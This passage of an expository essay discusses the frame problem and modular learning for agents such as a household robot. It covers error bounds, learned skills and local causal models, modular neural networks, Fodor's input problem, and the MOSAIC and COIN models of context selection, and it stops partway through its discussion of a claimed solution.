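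The guarantee covers only cases from the same distribution. If the household starts keeping its spoons in its cups, the 99.8% figure no longer applies. Even in the old household, the rule about lifting could be wrong every time a cup had a spoon in it, if such cups were rare enough. In general, a rule with an overall error of ε can have an error as high as ε/p on a group that makes up a proportion p of cases. A module's tolerated error is therefore more informative if it applies to a narrow range of contexts, such as cups with something in them.

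Narrow contexts provide fewer examples, though. To be 95% confident that a rule holds at least 99% of the time, the robot needs about 300 successes in a row. If one cup in 500 has a spoon in it, getting 300 examples with spoons would take about 150,000 lifts, unless someone put spoons in cups for practice.

Long chains of reasoning are also a problem. With 100 premises, each 99% valid, the errors add up to 100% and the guarantee disappears. Juba proves that no better guarantee is possible without more information about the distribution, because each premise might fail in a different 1% of cases, so that every case contains exactly one failure.

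Things are a little better if the failures are independent. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step gets through 100 steps without a mistake with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So the robot makes at least one mistake in nearly two-thirds of its attempts. To get through 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, it would have to be about 99.9% reliable at each step. Real failures are seldom fully independent, though. If most of them happen because the gripper is wet, they will cluster, and more attempts will be free of mistakes than the formula predicts.

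### From wrong predictions to lost reward

A mistaken prediction does not always matter. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the *simulation lemma* to study how agents explore. The lemma relates errors in a world model to errors in the reward that an agent expects, provided the agent follows the same policy in the model and in the real world.

The lemma uses a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward counts for γ times as much if it comes one step later, so with γ = 0.9 roughly the next 10 steps matter, and with γ = 0.99 roughly the next 100. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total can be at most 1/(1 − γ). Let e be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states at any step. For instance, e is 0.01 if the model predicts that the grip will certainly hold when it actually holds 99% of the time. If the model is right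 about the rewards themselves, the original lemma limits the error in the expected total to

γe / (1 − γ)²

This is often far too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out. The usual proof allows the model to misplace another share e of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They instead keep track of how much the predicted and actual distributions still overlap. At least 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)^t is left after t steps. With e = 0.01 and t = 100, that is the same 37% as before. It doesn't require the failures to be independent, because the lemma limits the error in every state and not just on average. The resulting bound is

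1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

| Discount factor γ | Error per step e | Largest possible total reward | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100 | 198 | 66.4 |

With a 1% error, an agent loses at most about 8% of the possible reward over a short period but can lose half of it over a long one. In the last row, the original bound is larger than the total reward, so it places no useful limit on the loss.

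Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve on their bound without further assumptions. Their proof compares two worlds. One gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives none. A robot that expected the first world and lived in the second would overestimate its reward by exactly the bound. In a kitchen, an error would lose this much reward if it destroyed the robot's only gripper. Most errors are easier to undo, so the actual loss will usually be smaller.

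Planning weakens the guarantee because an agent that plans with a faulty model will pick whichever policy looks best in the model, and that policy may look good only because of the model's mistakes. Lobel and Parr show that the agent's loss, compared with the best possible policy, is at most twice the bound. With e = 1%, the agent loses at most 1.7 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, but the limit rises to 99.5 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, which is almost no guarantee. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods use a learned model to predict fewer than 10 steps at a time because such errors grow rapidly.

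A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error in any state with the average error over the states that the policy visits in the model. A module for fetching cups can then have a useful guarantee even if it is wrong about the garden, as long as its policy never takes it there. But the average can hide a serious error in a state that the policy seldom visits, and the guarantee must be recalculated whenever the policy changes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's proof that improvements have to come from how the model learns, since better mathematics can't reduce the bound. For instance, the model can be trained to avoid the errors that matter most to the policies that will use it.

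An agent can also keep its chains of prediction short by looking at the world more often. If each step is 99% reliable and the robot plans only 10 steps before looking at the kitchen again, each plan has about a 90% chance of containing no mistake. Dennett thought that people stay out of trouble partly by checking often. But checking can't undo damage, such as a broken phone, and it finds errors only in the variables it covers. The robot could confirm the cup's position after every step and still miss that the phone had fallen.

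## Can agents learn modules that are accurate within their own contexts?

To build a module from experience, an agent has to learn how the module should behave and the boundaries of the contexts where it applies. A kitchen robot could practise lifting cups until it almost never dropped one, and still not know that the skill goes wrong when a phone is leaning on the cup. Researchers have tried to learn modules as skills, local models of the world and loosely connected parts of a neural network. Their results suggest that learning the behaviour is much easier than learning the boundaries.

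### Skills that start and stop

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. In the simplest version, the agent chooses one small action at a time, such as a slight turn of a joint. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed a larger unit called an *option*, which has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the agent may start the option;
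- a policy, which picks the actions while the option is running;
- a *termination function*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

A robot's option for opening a cupboard might start whenever a closed door is within reach. Its policy would have the robot grip the handle and pull, and the option would end once the door was open or had not moved for five seconds.

Predicting the results of whole skills instead of single steps can reduce the build-up of errors in long plans. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) points out that a model of whole skills needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time. If each skill takes 10 steps, a 100-step plan needs only 10 predictions, which leaves fewer chances for error as long as the robot can predict the result of a skill as reliably as the result of a single step. The disadvantage is rigidity. A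 robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to work out the movements each time, but it may fail to open a door that needs a push and a jiggle.

Most early methods for learning options first looked for useful subgoals and then trained a policy to reach each one. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained the options' policies, their termination functions and the choice among options together, using only the reward for the task. Their agent picks an option and follows its policy. After each action, the termination function determines whether the option continues or stops, and when it stops, the agent picks another. Training makes rewarding actions more likely, and makes stopping more likely where the agent expects less reward from continuing the current option than from choosing again.

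In one test, the agent moved through a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. It had to reach a goal in one of the doorways, and a third of its moves failed and sent it to a random neighbouring square. After 1,000 attempts, the goal moved to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the agent with options learned the original task about as quickly as two agents that learned only single moves, and it recovered faster when the goal moved. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had specified doorways as stopping places. In a later test on four Atari games, an agent with eight options outscored an earlier system without options on three of them.

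However, the options tended to get shorter as training went on. Let β be the probability that an option stops when the agent arrives in a new state. The value of arriving there is

(1 − β) × (value of carrying on) + β × (value of choosing afresh)

If the agent makes the best choice whenever it chooses afresh, choosing afresh can't be worth less than carrying on, because carrying on is one of the choices. So raising β never hurts, and it helps whenever another option is even slightly better. Training on reward alone therefore pushes β up until each skill lasts only a single action. In the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding a margin of 0.01 in favour of carrying on, so that training favours carrying on even when it is worth 5.000 and switching is worth 5.005. The margin works, but the designers added this preference for longer skills by hand.

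Options can also fail in the opposite direction. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) attributes both failures to badly chosen training settings. Either the options shrink to single actions, or one option never stops and controls the robot for the whole task. Both outcomes reduce the method to ordinary reinforcement learning. In one of the paper's sample paths, a robot uses three options, while in another it uses the same option in every state.

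Bacon and colleagues' agent also didn't learn initiation sets, the contexts in which its options were worth starting, although it did learn what the options should do and when they should end. The researchers assumed that every option could start anywhere, and called this perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) relaxes the assumption by giving each option its own learned attention to the agent's observations, but presents this only as a step towards learning initiation sets.

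### Models that hold in only part of the world

The modules of a world model can also be accurate only in certain contexts. In billiards, any ball can hit any other, so a diagram of what affects what over a whole game needs an arrow between every pair of balls. A factored model based on that diagram is no simpler than an unfactored one. But at most moments few balls are touching, and the rest move independently of each other.

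Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, define a *local causal model* to take advantage of this. It is the full diagram restricted to a limited set of states and actions, without the arrows that make no difference within that set. For example, a robot with two arms needs a joint model of them when they are close enough to touch, but can model them separately when they are far apart. This is closely related to context-specific independence, but their method also handles continuous quantities such as position.

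They used local models to get more training data out of the same experience. Suppose a robot has two recordings of a single moment in the kitchen. In each, its arm is moving a cup and the cat is walking across the floor. The method has four steps:

1. For each recording, work out which variables are affecting which at that moment. Pitis and colleagues call this table of effects a *mask*.
2. Use the mask to divide the variables into groups that don't affect one another, such as the arm with the cup, and the cat.
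3. Copy the first recording, but replace the cat's movements with those from the second.
4. Compute the mask for the new combination, and discard the combination if the groups now affect one another.

The last step matters because the cat in the second recording may have been standing where the arm was in the first. The gain can be very large, since n recordings with m independent groups allow up to n^m combinations. For example, 100 recordings with three groups could produce a million.

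One of their experiments used a version of the table-tennis game Pong with three groups of variables, one for each paddle and one for the ball. The agent learned only from a fixed set of recordings. With 25,000 real samples, its average success score was 13.2. Adding samples generated by seven learned world models raised the score to 18.5, while adding an equal number of recombined samples instead raised it to 43.8. With 250,000 real samples, recombination helped less, raising the score from 78.2 to 85.0. Pitis and colleagues estimate that recombination helped about as much as doubling the real data.

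In another experiment, with bouncing objects, the agent used a learned network to compute the masks and learned faster than it did without recombination. When the agent instead trained on the same network's predictions of the objects' next positions, it did badly. So a model can be good enough to tell whether two objects are about to interact without being good enough to predict what they will do. That would already be useful for containment, because a robot could slow down or look more closely whenever objects it models separately might interact.

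The agent that used true masks from the simulator always did best, and Pitis and colleagues describe its lead over the agent with learned masks as sizable. In two tasks that involved pushing or sliding objects, they assumed that objects more than 10 centimetres apart don't affect each other, instead of learning a mask. This worked well there, but in a kitchen it would wrongly treat a cup and a kettle at opposite ends of a tablecloth as independent.

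Recombination can also go wrong without any collision. Pitis and colleagues imagine two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within each room, the floor's condition is constant and seems unrelated to how things move. If the method treated floor and movement as independent groups and swapped them between rooms, it would produce recordings of someone walking normally across ice. The method therefore requires each group to follow the same rules in every recording it combines. *MoCoDA* (2022) extends the approach by using a learned local model to predict the results of new combinations, so the agent can train on situations that its recordings don't contain.

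An agent can also stay where a simple model is accurate. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020), in *CAMPs*, give the example of a household robot that can ignore the weather while it stays indoors. Their system tries constraints in a simulator and records which variables stop mattering under each. It then finds the best constraint for each training task and trains a neural network to predict a good constraint for a new task. It plans using only the variables that still matter under the predicted constraint, and treats any plan that breaks the constraint as a failure.

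In one test, a simulated robot had to reach an object in a building with about 20 movable obstacles. The system trained on 50 layouts and was tested on 10 new ones. It typically learned to constrain the robot to the emptier rooms, which made the obstacles elsewhere irrelevant, so it could drop them from its planning. Its average score, which was the reward minus a penalty for computing time, was 896. The same planner scored 242 without constraints, and 707 with constraints but without dropping the irrelevant variables. Much of the benefit therefore came from having fewer obstacles to avoid, and some came from planning with fewer variables. A planner designed specially for such problems scored 826.

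This supports the first premise of the modular argument. In all of Chitnis and colleagues' test domains, every variable could matter if the robot was free to do anything, but only a few mattered once it limited its own behaviour. The robot therefore partly made its contexts instead of finding them, though it gives up any better plan that breaks the constraint. In a dinner-making task that varied little from one occasion to the next, a directly learned policy did better than planning within a context, scoring −145 against −286. It seems an agent may not need to plan at all when situations are nearly identical.

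### Networks with loosely connected parts

The robot planner and the Pong agent both received their state variables from a designer. A neural network might instead form its own modules while learning directly from raw input. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built a network for this purpose. A *recurrent* network has a memory that it updates at every step, and theirs divides this memory among several modules. Each step has four stages:

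1. Every module compares the current input with what it is looking for, and gets a relevance score.
2. The modules with the highest scores become active. The designer fixes how many.
3. Each active module updates its own memory by its own learned rule, while the inactive ones keep theirs exactly as it was.
4. The active modules read a limited amount of information from the others.

The third stage builds the sleeping dog strategy into the network, so an inactive module can't make mistakes in copying what hasn't changed.

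Goyal and colleagues tested this with a memory task in which a network read a short string of characters, then a long run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the string. Every network learned the task perfectly in training, with 50 blanks. With 200 blanks, the modular network still had an error of 0.00, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had an error of 3.56 or 4.32, depending on its size. A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, had an error of 0.54. The modular network had a distinct pattern of active modules during the blanks, which suggests that it had learned to treat waiting as a separate context.

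After training on videos of four bouncing balls, the modular network also predicted the movements of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did. This result fits the idea that modules work independently until their objects collide. The modules still had to communicate, since performance on the memory task suffered when Goyal and colleagues removed communication between them.

Results were more mixed when the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They were trained on small images and tested on larger ones, 19 pixels on each side. With four of its six modules active at each step, the modular network was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the better LSTM. Its accuracy was 43.1% with five active and 56.2% with all six. So having modules was not enough to beat the LSTM, and the benefit depended on how many were active, which the designers had to choose.

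### Does training find the right division?

A modular network can succeed without dividing the work sensibly, perhaps because it is easier to train or has more capacity. To distinguish these advantages from those of a sensible division, *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tests modular networks on artificial tasks built with a known correct division.

Each example in these tasks consists of some numbers and a label for the context, which determines what the network should do with the numbers. For instance, if the numbers are 1 and 2, the right answer is 3 in an adding context and 2 in a multiplying context. The tasks had between 2 and 32 such rules, and each modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules. Its output was a weighted sum of the modules' outputs:

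output = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p_R y_R

Here y₁ is the output of the first module, p₁ is its share of control, and R is the number of modules. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- a single network with no modules;
- a modular network that learned the shares from both the numbers and the context label;
- a modular network that learned the shares from the context label alone;
- a modular network with fixed shares, which gave each rule its own module.

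The experiments covered about 20,000 networks. The design with fixed shares did best in most comparisons and learned faster, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. This is good evidence for the second premise, because it shows that a module with the right job can learn to do it well. But with only a few rules, a single network was often just as good and sometimes better.

The networks that had to learn their own shares were disappointing. The ordinary modular design beat the single network, but usually by a small margin, and it seldom gave each rule its own module. Using only the context label helped a little. The networks still didn't find the right division, even though they were capable of it and the label identified the rule that applied. The problem got worse with more rules.

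One symptom was *collapse*, in which a few modules do most of the work and others do little or nothing. Mittal and colleagues measure it in two ways, the simpler of which looks at the least-used module:

collapse = 1 − R × (average share of the least-used module)

With four equally common rules and four equally used modules, each module has an average share of 0.25 and the collapse score is 0. If the least-used module has a share of 0.1, the score is 0.6. If one module is never used, the score is 1, and another module must be handling more than one rule. If a kitchen robot's module for carrying open vessels also handled closed jars and hot pans, the robot would lose the advantage of narrow contexts, because retraining the module for one could make it worse at the others.

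The formula for the output suggests how collapse could start. When the network makes a mistake, the correction to each module's output is proportional to that module's share. A module with a share of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the correction it would get with a share of 1. So a module that happens to do slightly better at the beginning may get a larger share, therefore more training, and therefore a still larger share.

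Forcing the modules to share the work equally would prevent collapse, but it wouldn't be enough. Mittal and colleagues point out that a network that assigns its modules at random uses all of them equally but has no useful division of labour. Each module would handle a bit of everything. An agent needs modules that differ in a way that matches how its contexts differ, and rewarding it for right answers evidently isn't enough to produce them.

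These were small networks trained on artificial problems, without the devices engineers add to encourage specialisation. The results are strong evidence against relying on ordinary training alone, but they don't rule out better methods. Mittal and colleagues suggest several, including changes to the architecture and penalties for uneven use. Goyal and colleagues' limit on the number of active modules is a similar device, and it produced useful specialisation on simple tasks.

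### How much did the designer supply?

If training doesn't reliably find the division, a designer can provide it. In *Beyond Tabula-Rasa*, Karkus, Mirza and colleagues (2020) did this for a physical version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a maze. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Their simulated robot saw the maze only through a camera on its body and pushed the boxes by rolling into them.

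The robot had three modules. A perception module turned the camera images into a flat map, a planning module used the map to choose a direction, and a control module moved the robot one square in that direction. The perception module learned from correct maps supplied by the simulator, the planning module from rewards for solving puzzles, and the control module from rewards for completing each move properly.

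On the hardest puzzles, which had four boxes, the modular robot succeeded 78.7% of the time. Single networks with the same camera view, trained in several different ways, succeeded between 0% and 1.5% of the time. The best earlier result was 9.4%, but that agent had a view from above and much less time, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

This looks like an overwhelming victory for modules, until one considers what else the modular robot received. Karkus and colleagues also tested single networks with more help:

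| Agent | Information while solving the puzzle | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Camera on the robot | 0–1.5% |
| Single network | View from above | 27.9% |
| Single network, with extra rewards for reaching neighbouring states of the puzzle | View from above and correct map | 77.0% |
| Modular | Camera on the robot | 78.7% |
| Modular | Camera on the robot and correct map | 81.8% |

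Once a single network had the map and the extra rewards, it came within five percentage points of the modular robot that had the correct map. The comparison is rough, because the agents used different learning algorithms and the single network had learned to break the puzzle's rules, for example by recovering boxes stuck against a wall. Even so, most of the original gap seems to have come from knowing what to represent and reward. Karkus and colleagues also found that details of the controller's rewards, such as requiring it to finish near the centre of a square, made a large difference.

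Bryson argues in *Modularity and Specialized Learning* that a learner does better the more information its designer provides, and that modules are a good way to provide it because each can have the senses and form of memory that suit its job. One of her robots had a module for sonar, which sometimes makes objects seem to jump closer or further away. The module ignored a sudden jump unless the next two readings confirmed it. Another module remembered where the robot had bumped into things, but only for a few yards, because the robot's estimate of its own position soon became unreliable. Neither rule would have suited the other module. Bryson says some of the settings were "learned off-line by the developer".

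The same is true of more recent systems that combine ready-made modules. Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent whose modules contained hand-written rules (such as never stepping forward if there is lava ahead), previously trained skills and recordings of past behaviour. The better version of the agent needed less practice than the comparison systems in all four test environments. But an agent that already knows about lava ought to learn faster than one that has to find out. The experiment shows that modules are a convenient way to add such knowledge, but not that an agent could have acquired it alone.

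Some benefits come from the modular design itself. When Karkus and colleagues replaced the rolling robot with a four-legged one, they had to train a new controller but could keep the old planner. Given the correct map, the four-legged robot solved 73.7% of the hard puzzles, compared with 81.8% for the rolling one, though it had twice as much time. Separate modules also make mistakes easier to locate, because researchers can measure how much each learned module lowers the success rate, which they couldn't do with a single network. The rolling robot's controller solved 94.3% of the puzzles with perfect instructions. Adding the learned planner reduced this to 81.8%, and adding learned perception reduced it to 78.7%, so the planner was the obvious part to improve.

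A designer could divide Sokoban into seeing, planning and moving because the puzzle has fixed rules and a regular grid. A kitchen has no obvious division, and a household robot would meet contexts its designer never considered. In their 2025 survey, Klissarov and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear what makes a good structure, or on which problems finding one helps. They group methods for finding skills by where the information comes from: the agent's own experience, existing recordings, or large pretrained models such as language models. A language model can suggest sensible steps for making tea, so the robot doesn't have to discover them. But this division comes from what people have written about kitchens, and the robot still has to learn how each step works in its own kitchen.

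They also observe that discovering skills takes computing time and practice, so it is worthwhile only if the skills save more than that later. If a robot needs 10,000 practice runs to find a useful set of skills, and the skills save it 200 runs on each new task, it has to learn 50 tasks to make up for the practice. If the household changes its habits after 30 tasks and the skills stop helping, the robot would have needed fewer runs to learn each task separately.

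## What decides which module applies?

A household robot with excellent modules for making tea, cleaning cupboards and carrying hot pans also needs a way to select the right one. Otherwise it might fill a cup that somebody wanted it to put away. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, every example came with a label identifying its context, which a robot in a kitchen would not have, and the networks still seldom learned to give each context its own module.

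### Fodor's input problem

In 2000 Fodor argued that a mind made entirely of modules could not manage this. Stephens sets out the argument, which Fodor called the *input problem*. Imagine a mind with two modules. M1 switches on only for representations of type P1, and M2 only for those of type P2. So before either module starts, something must determine which type a representation belongs to. Fodor asked whether this sorter is itself specialised:

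- If a single sorter handles every representation, the mind contains a general mechanism that has to work out what each situation calls for. That brings back the broad frame problem.
- If each module has its own specialised sorter, something must send representations to the right sorter, and the same question arises again.

Fodor's main example comes from research on a logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people see that they must turn over the E to check the rule, but many forget the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. People do much better with some concrete versions of the puzzle, and the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explained this by proposing an evolved module for detecting cheats in social exchanges. Fodor replied that something must first recognise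 a situation as a social exchange. The clues are often very subtle, and he thought that interpreting them "takes thinking", which is what the module was meant to replace. A robot has a similar difficulty when somebody holds out a cup to it, because the person may want it to fill the cup, wash it or just hold it for a moment.

Fodor saw one possible way out, which was to let the senses do the first sorting, since everything passes through them. But the senses would then have to be the least specialised part of the mind. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, finds this odd because perception is Fodor's standard example of a modular system. He argues that the input problem shows at most that some modules are less specialised than others. He also denies that processing must run from general mechanisms to specific ones, since a narrow mechanism can have many outputs and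 so feed many modules. For instance, ten simple yes-or-no tests could distinguish up to 1,024 contexts.

A general sorter is also less of a threat than Fodor suggests because, as Carruthers noted, a mechanism can accept any input and still consult very little information. A postal sorting machine accepts any letter but avoids the frame problem by reading only the postcode. The input problem therefore depends partly on whether contexts have a similar cue that is reliable and takes little computation to detect. Hot pans have one, because a heat sensor can detect them, but social exchanges probably don't.

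### Competition instead of sorting

Wheeler distinguishes acting flexibly within a context from adapting to new ones. A good module can largely handle the frame problem within a context, but the selector has to deal with what Wheeler calls the "inter-context" frame problem, which includes Dreyfus's regress. The selector has to switch to a familiar context when one fits and notice when none does.

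The main reply to Fodor is that every module can receive the inputs and the modules can compete for control, so nothing needs to sort the inputs first. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* supposes that all the modules that could process an input are ready to do so, but that there are not enough resources to run them all. In his example, he wakes up and sees that the street is wet. Normally he would infer that it had rained. But the street is washed on the first of every month, and if he remembers that today is the first, he won't draw that conclusion. Sperber denies that a higher-level process has to trigger this memory. The wet street and the date are both on his mind, which makes the fact about street-washing more salient, and salient facts get more resources. The whole system can then respond to context even though each process in it is purely local.

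This removes the sorter, but it assumes that the date was already on his mind. Otherwise, nothing in the example would have prompted him to think of it, and he would have wrongly concluded that it had rained. Sperber offers his and Wilson's account of relevance as a subtler alternative to salience, but it depends in the same way on how memory is organised. He calls the idea a "vague line of investigation" that Fodor has not ruled out.

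Wheeler and Dreyfus also do without a sorter, but they describe the agent as a dynamical system, whose parts continually influence each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus was impressed by Freeman's work on the dynamics of the brain, in which past experience leaves "a repertoire of attractors". An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, like a hollow that a ball rolls into on uneven ground. The agent's perception determines where the ball starts, and the hollow it reaches determines the response, so nothing has to examine the hollows and choose one. But this works only if experience has put the hollows in the right places, and according to the encyclopedia, Dreyfus doesn't explain how an agent works out what is relevant in an unusual case. We need a version precise enough to test before we can judge whether competition can select the right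 module.

### MOSAIC: control goes to the best predictor

One such version is MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement. Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (2001), in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control*, give each module three parts:

- a *forward model*, which predicts the next state from the present state and the command to the muscles;
- a *controller*, which produces the command needed to reach a desired state;
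- a *responsibility predictor*, which uses cues such as an object's shape to estimate, before the movement starts, how likely the module is to be the right one.

During a movement, every forward model makes a prediction, and modules with smaller errors get more control. Let eᵢ be the error of module i, σ² the variance of the noise, and πᵢ the prior probability from the responsibility predictor. If the noise is Gaussian, the module's share of control is

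πᵢ exp(−eᵢ² / 2σ²) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all the modules)

Suppose a robot has modules for light, medium and heavy objects and picks up a light one. The priors are equal, the noise has a variance of 1, and the modules' errors are 0.5, 1 and 2:

| Module | Error e | exp(−e²/2) | Share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5 | 0.88 | 54% |
| Medium | 1 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Heavy | 2 | 0.14 | 8% |

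The command to the arm is an average of the three controllers' commands, weighted by these shares. The shares also determine how much each module learns from the movement, so a module gets most of its training in the contexts it already predicts well.

Haruno and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to follow a path while holding an object. Every five seconds, the object changed to one with a different mass, springiness and resistance to movement. At first, the three modules predicted equally badly and shared control about equally. After 200 runs of 30 seconds, each module had specialised in one object. The objects' true masses were 1, 5 and 8 kilograms. The forward models' estimates were all within about 0.01 kilograms of these, while the controllers' estimates were off by up to about 0.13 kilograms. Control switched between the modules at roughly the right moments, with occasional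 mistakes.

An earlier system used a single network to assign control in the same task, and it did less well despite having more adjustable weights. Haruno and colleagues attribute this to the network having to divide up all the contexts by itself and having only one error signal to learn from. In MOSAIC, the modules divide the contexts among themselves, and each has its own error. This is a good answer to the input problem as Fodor stated it, because nothing has to classify an object before the modules can start work. Something does have to compare the modules' errors, but it needs only one number from each module and no knowledge of cups or kettles.

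The test favoured the model in some ways. There were as many modules as objects, and the researchers tuned σ by hand, which strongly affects how sharply the modules compete. A later version in the same paper learns σ and how often contexts change, so it is less likely to switch modules because of momentary noise. When the object changed every 200 steps, this version's errors were less than half the original's, but with changes every 50 steps it did slightly worse than the original.

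MOSAIC can also handle some new objects by blending modules. Haruno and colleagues trained four modules on four objects and then introduced a fifth whose properties lay between theirs. The ideal blend of the four modules, calculated from the objects' properties, was 15%, 20%, 35% and 30%. The actual blend averaged 14%, 25%, 33% and 28%, and the arm performed about as well as with familiar objects. A weighted average of the modules always lies within the range they cover. Haruno and colleagues expected worse results for objects outside that range, and left open how the model could deal with them.

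However, a module can predict accurately and still be the wrong one for the task. The modules for making tea and for cleaning the cupboard may predict the lifting of a cup equally well, so the robot can't tell from their errors which job it should be doing. It needs a spoken request or some other cue. The errors also don't cover anything outside the modules' footprints. If a phone is leaning on the cup, a module that predicts the cup's movement perfectly will get control, and the robot will knock the phone off the shelf.

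The prediction errors also arrive only after the robot has begun to act. Until then, control depends entirely on the responsibility predictors, which can be wrong. Haruno and colleagues trained the model on a light object that always had one shape and a heavy object that always had another. Then they gave the heavy object the light object's shape. The light module took control before the movement began, and the heavy module replaced it soon after the movement started, once the prediction errors came in.

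The more strongly the robot trusted the cue, the longer this takes. Suppose the light object in the table looks heavy, so the priors are 10% for light, 10% for medium and 80% for heavy. After one set of errors, the heavy module still has the largest share, at 42%. If the errors stay the same for five steps and the robot combines them, the light module's share rises to about 87%.

A five-step delay matters little when the worst result is a jerky lift. But if the robot is pouring boiling water into a cracked glass, the first large error comes when the damage is already done. Before an irreversible action, the robot needs reliable cues or a small, safe trial action that would reveal the context. It could nudge the cup to see whether anything was leaning on it, or pour in a little warm water first. Some actions, such as cutting a rope, have no harmless trial version.

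### COIN: noticing that a context is new

In MOSAIC, the designer sets the number of modules. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose a model of human movement, called COIN, that can add them. Each of its memories describes how the world behaves in one context, and it always allows for the possibility that the present context is new. For every movement, the model goes through four steps:

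1. It calculates the probability of each known context, and of a new one, from what usually follows the previous context and from any cue, such as how an object looks.
2. It averages what the memories predict, weighted by these probabilities, and acts on the average.
3. It recalculates the probabilities after feeling the result.
4. It updates every memory in proportion to its context's new probability. If a new context is probable enough, it creates a memory for that too.

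An agent can recognise something new without having a description of it. As a simplified example, suppose a robot knows that empty cups weigh about 300 grams and full ones about 600, each with a standard deviation of 50. It gives each of these contexts a prior probability of 45% and leaves 10% for a new kind of object. A new object could weigh almost anything, so its distribution is broad, with a mean of 500 grams and a standard deviation of 500. If the robot lifts something that weighs 650 grams, the probability that the context is new is only about 3%, because full cups often weigh that much. At 750 grams it is 64%, and at 900 grams it is almost 100%. The broad distribution fits no particular weight well, but it fits these last two much better than the narrow distributions do.

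In one of Heald and colleagues' simulations, a person handles three identical-looking cups and a sugar bowl. The model forms only three memories for the four objects, because switching to one of the cups isn't surprising enough to create a new memory.

Their experiments on people used a robotic handle that could push the hand sideways as it reached for a target. Eight people first made 50 movements without force. They then practised about 125 movements against a force in one direction, followed by 15 against the opposite force, which cancelled most of what they had learned. Finally, the machine held their hands on a straight path, so they made no errors, and measured how hard they pushed. For a while, they pushed as if the first force had returned. Researchers already knew about this effect, called *spontaneous recovery*. One established explanation is that people have a fast and a slow learning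 process, and the slow one retains the earlier training after the fast one has adjusted.

COIN instead attributes the effect to an intact memory of the first force, which people start using again because that force was the most common one. Heald and colleagues compared the two explanations by testing eight more people, bringing the first force back for two movements near the start of the final phase. The fast-and-slow explanation predicts a short-lived response, while COIN predicts a strong and lasting one, because the two movements are good evidence that the first context is back. The response was strong and lasted until the end of the experiment. COIN fitted the data better for six of the eight people in each group.

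Another 24 people learned to associate two targets with forces in different directions. The researchers then sometimes combined a target with the wrong force and measured how much the memory for the first context changed. It changed most when both the target and the force belonged to that context, least when neither did, and by an intermediate amount when only one did. This pattern was absent before training. It matches the fourth step of the model, in which an uncertain agent divides what it learns among its memories instead of choosing one.

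With settings fitted to these 40 people, the model also reproduced several of other researchers' earlier findings. For example, people adapt faster to a force they have met before, even if their movements have since returned to normal. In COIN, most of this speedup comes from what Heald and colleagues call *apparent learning*. People more readily expect the context their memory of the force belongs to, but the memory itself doesn't improve any faster the second time.

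Other models can explain some of the same behaviour. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* argues that cues can affect movement through simple association, much as a bell can make a dog expect food. The paper's model doesn't account for spontaneous recovery or faster relearning, but extended versions of an older model without explicit contexts can produce both. So Heald and colleagues' results, especially the lasting response to two movements, support the view that people infer contexts, but don't prove that the brain does COIN's calculations.

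For a robot choosing between contexts, COIN goes further than MOSAIC because it can treat a situation as new instead of forcing it into a familiar category. But the experimenters had already reduced the situation to one or two cues and one force, so neither the people nor the model had to work out that the force mattered and the colour of the laboratory walls did not. COIN infers a context from relevant features but doesn't select those features. A new memory also contains little at first. It records that the object was unexpectedly heavy, but not that the object is a doorstop and doesn't belong in the cupboard.

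### A claimed solution

Santiago and Lendaris (2005) made a much bolder claim in *Reinforcement Learning and the Frame Problem*. They traced the frame problem to the nature of symbolic processing, argued that neural networks could represent as much as symbolic systems, and identified a related frame problem for networks. They wrote that this related problem "is solved through the use of contextual reinforcement learning".

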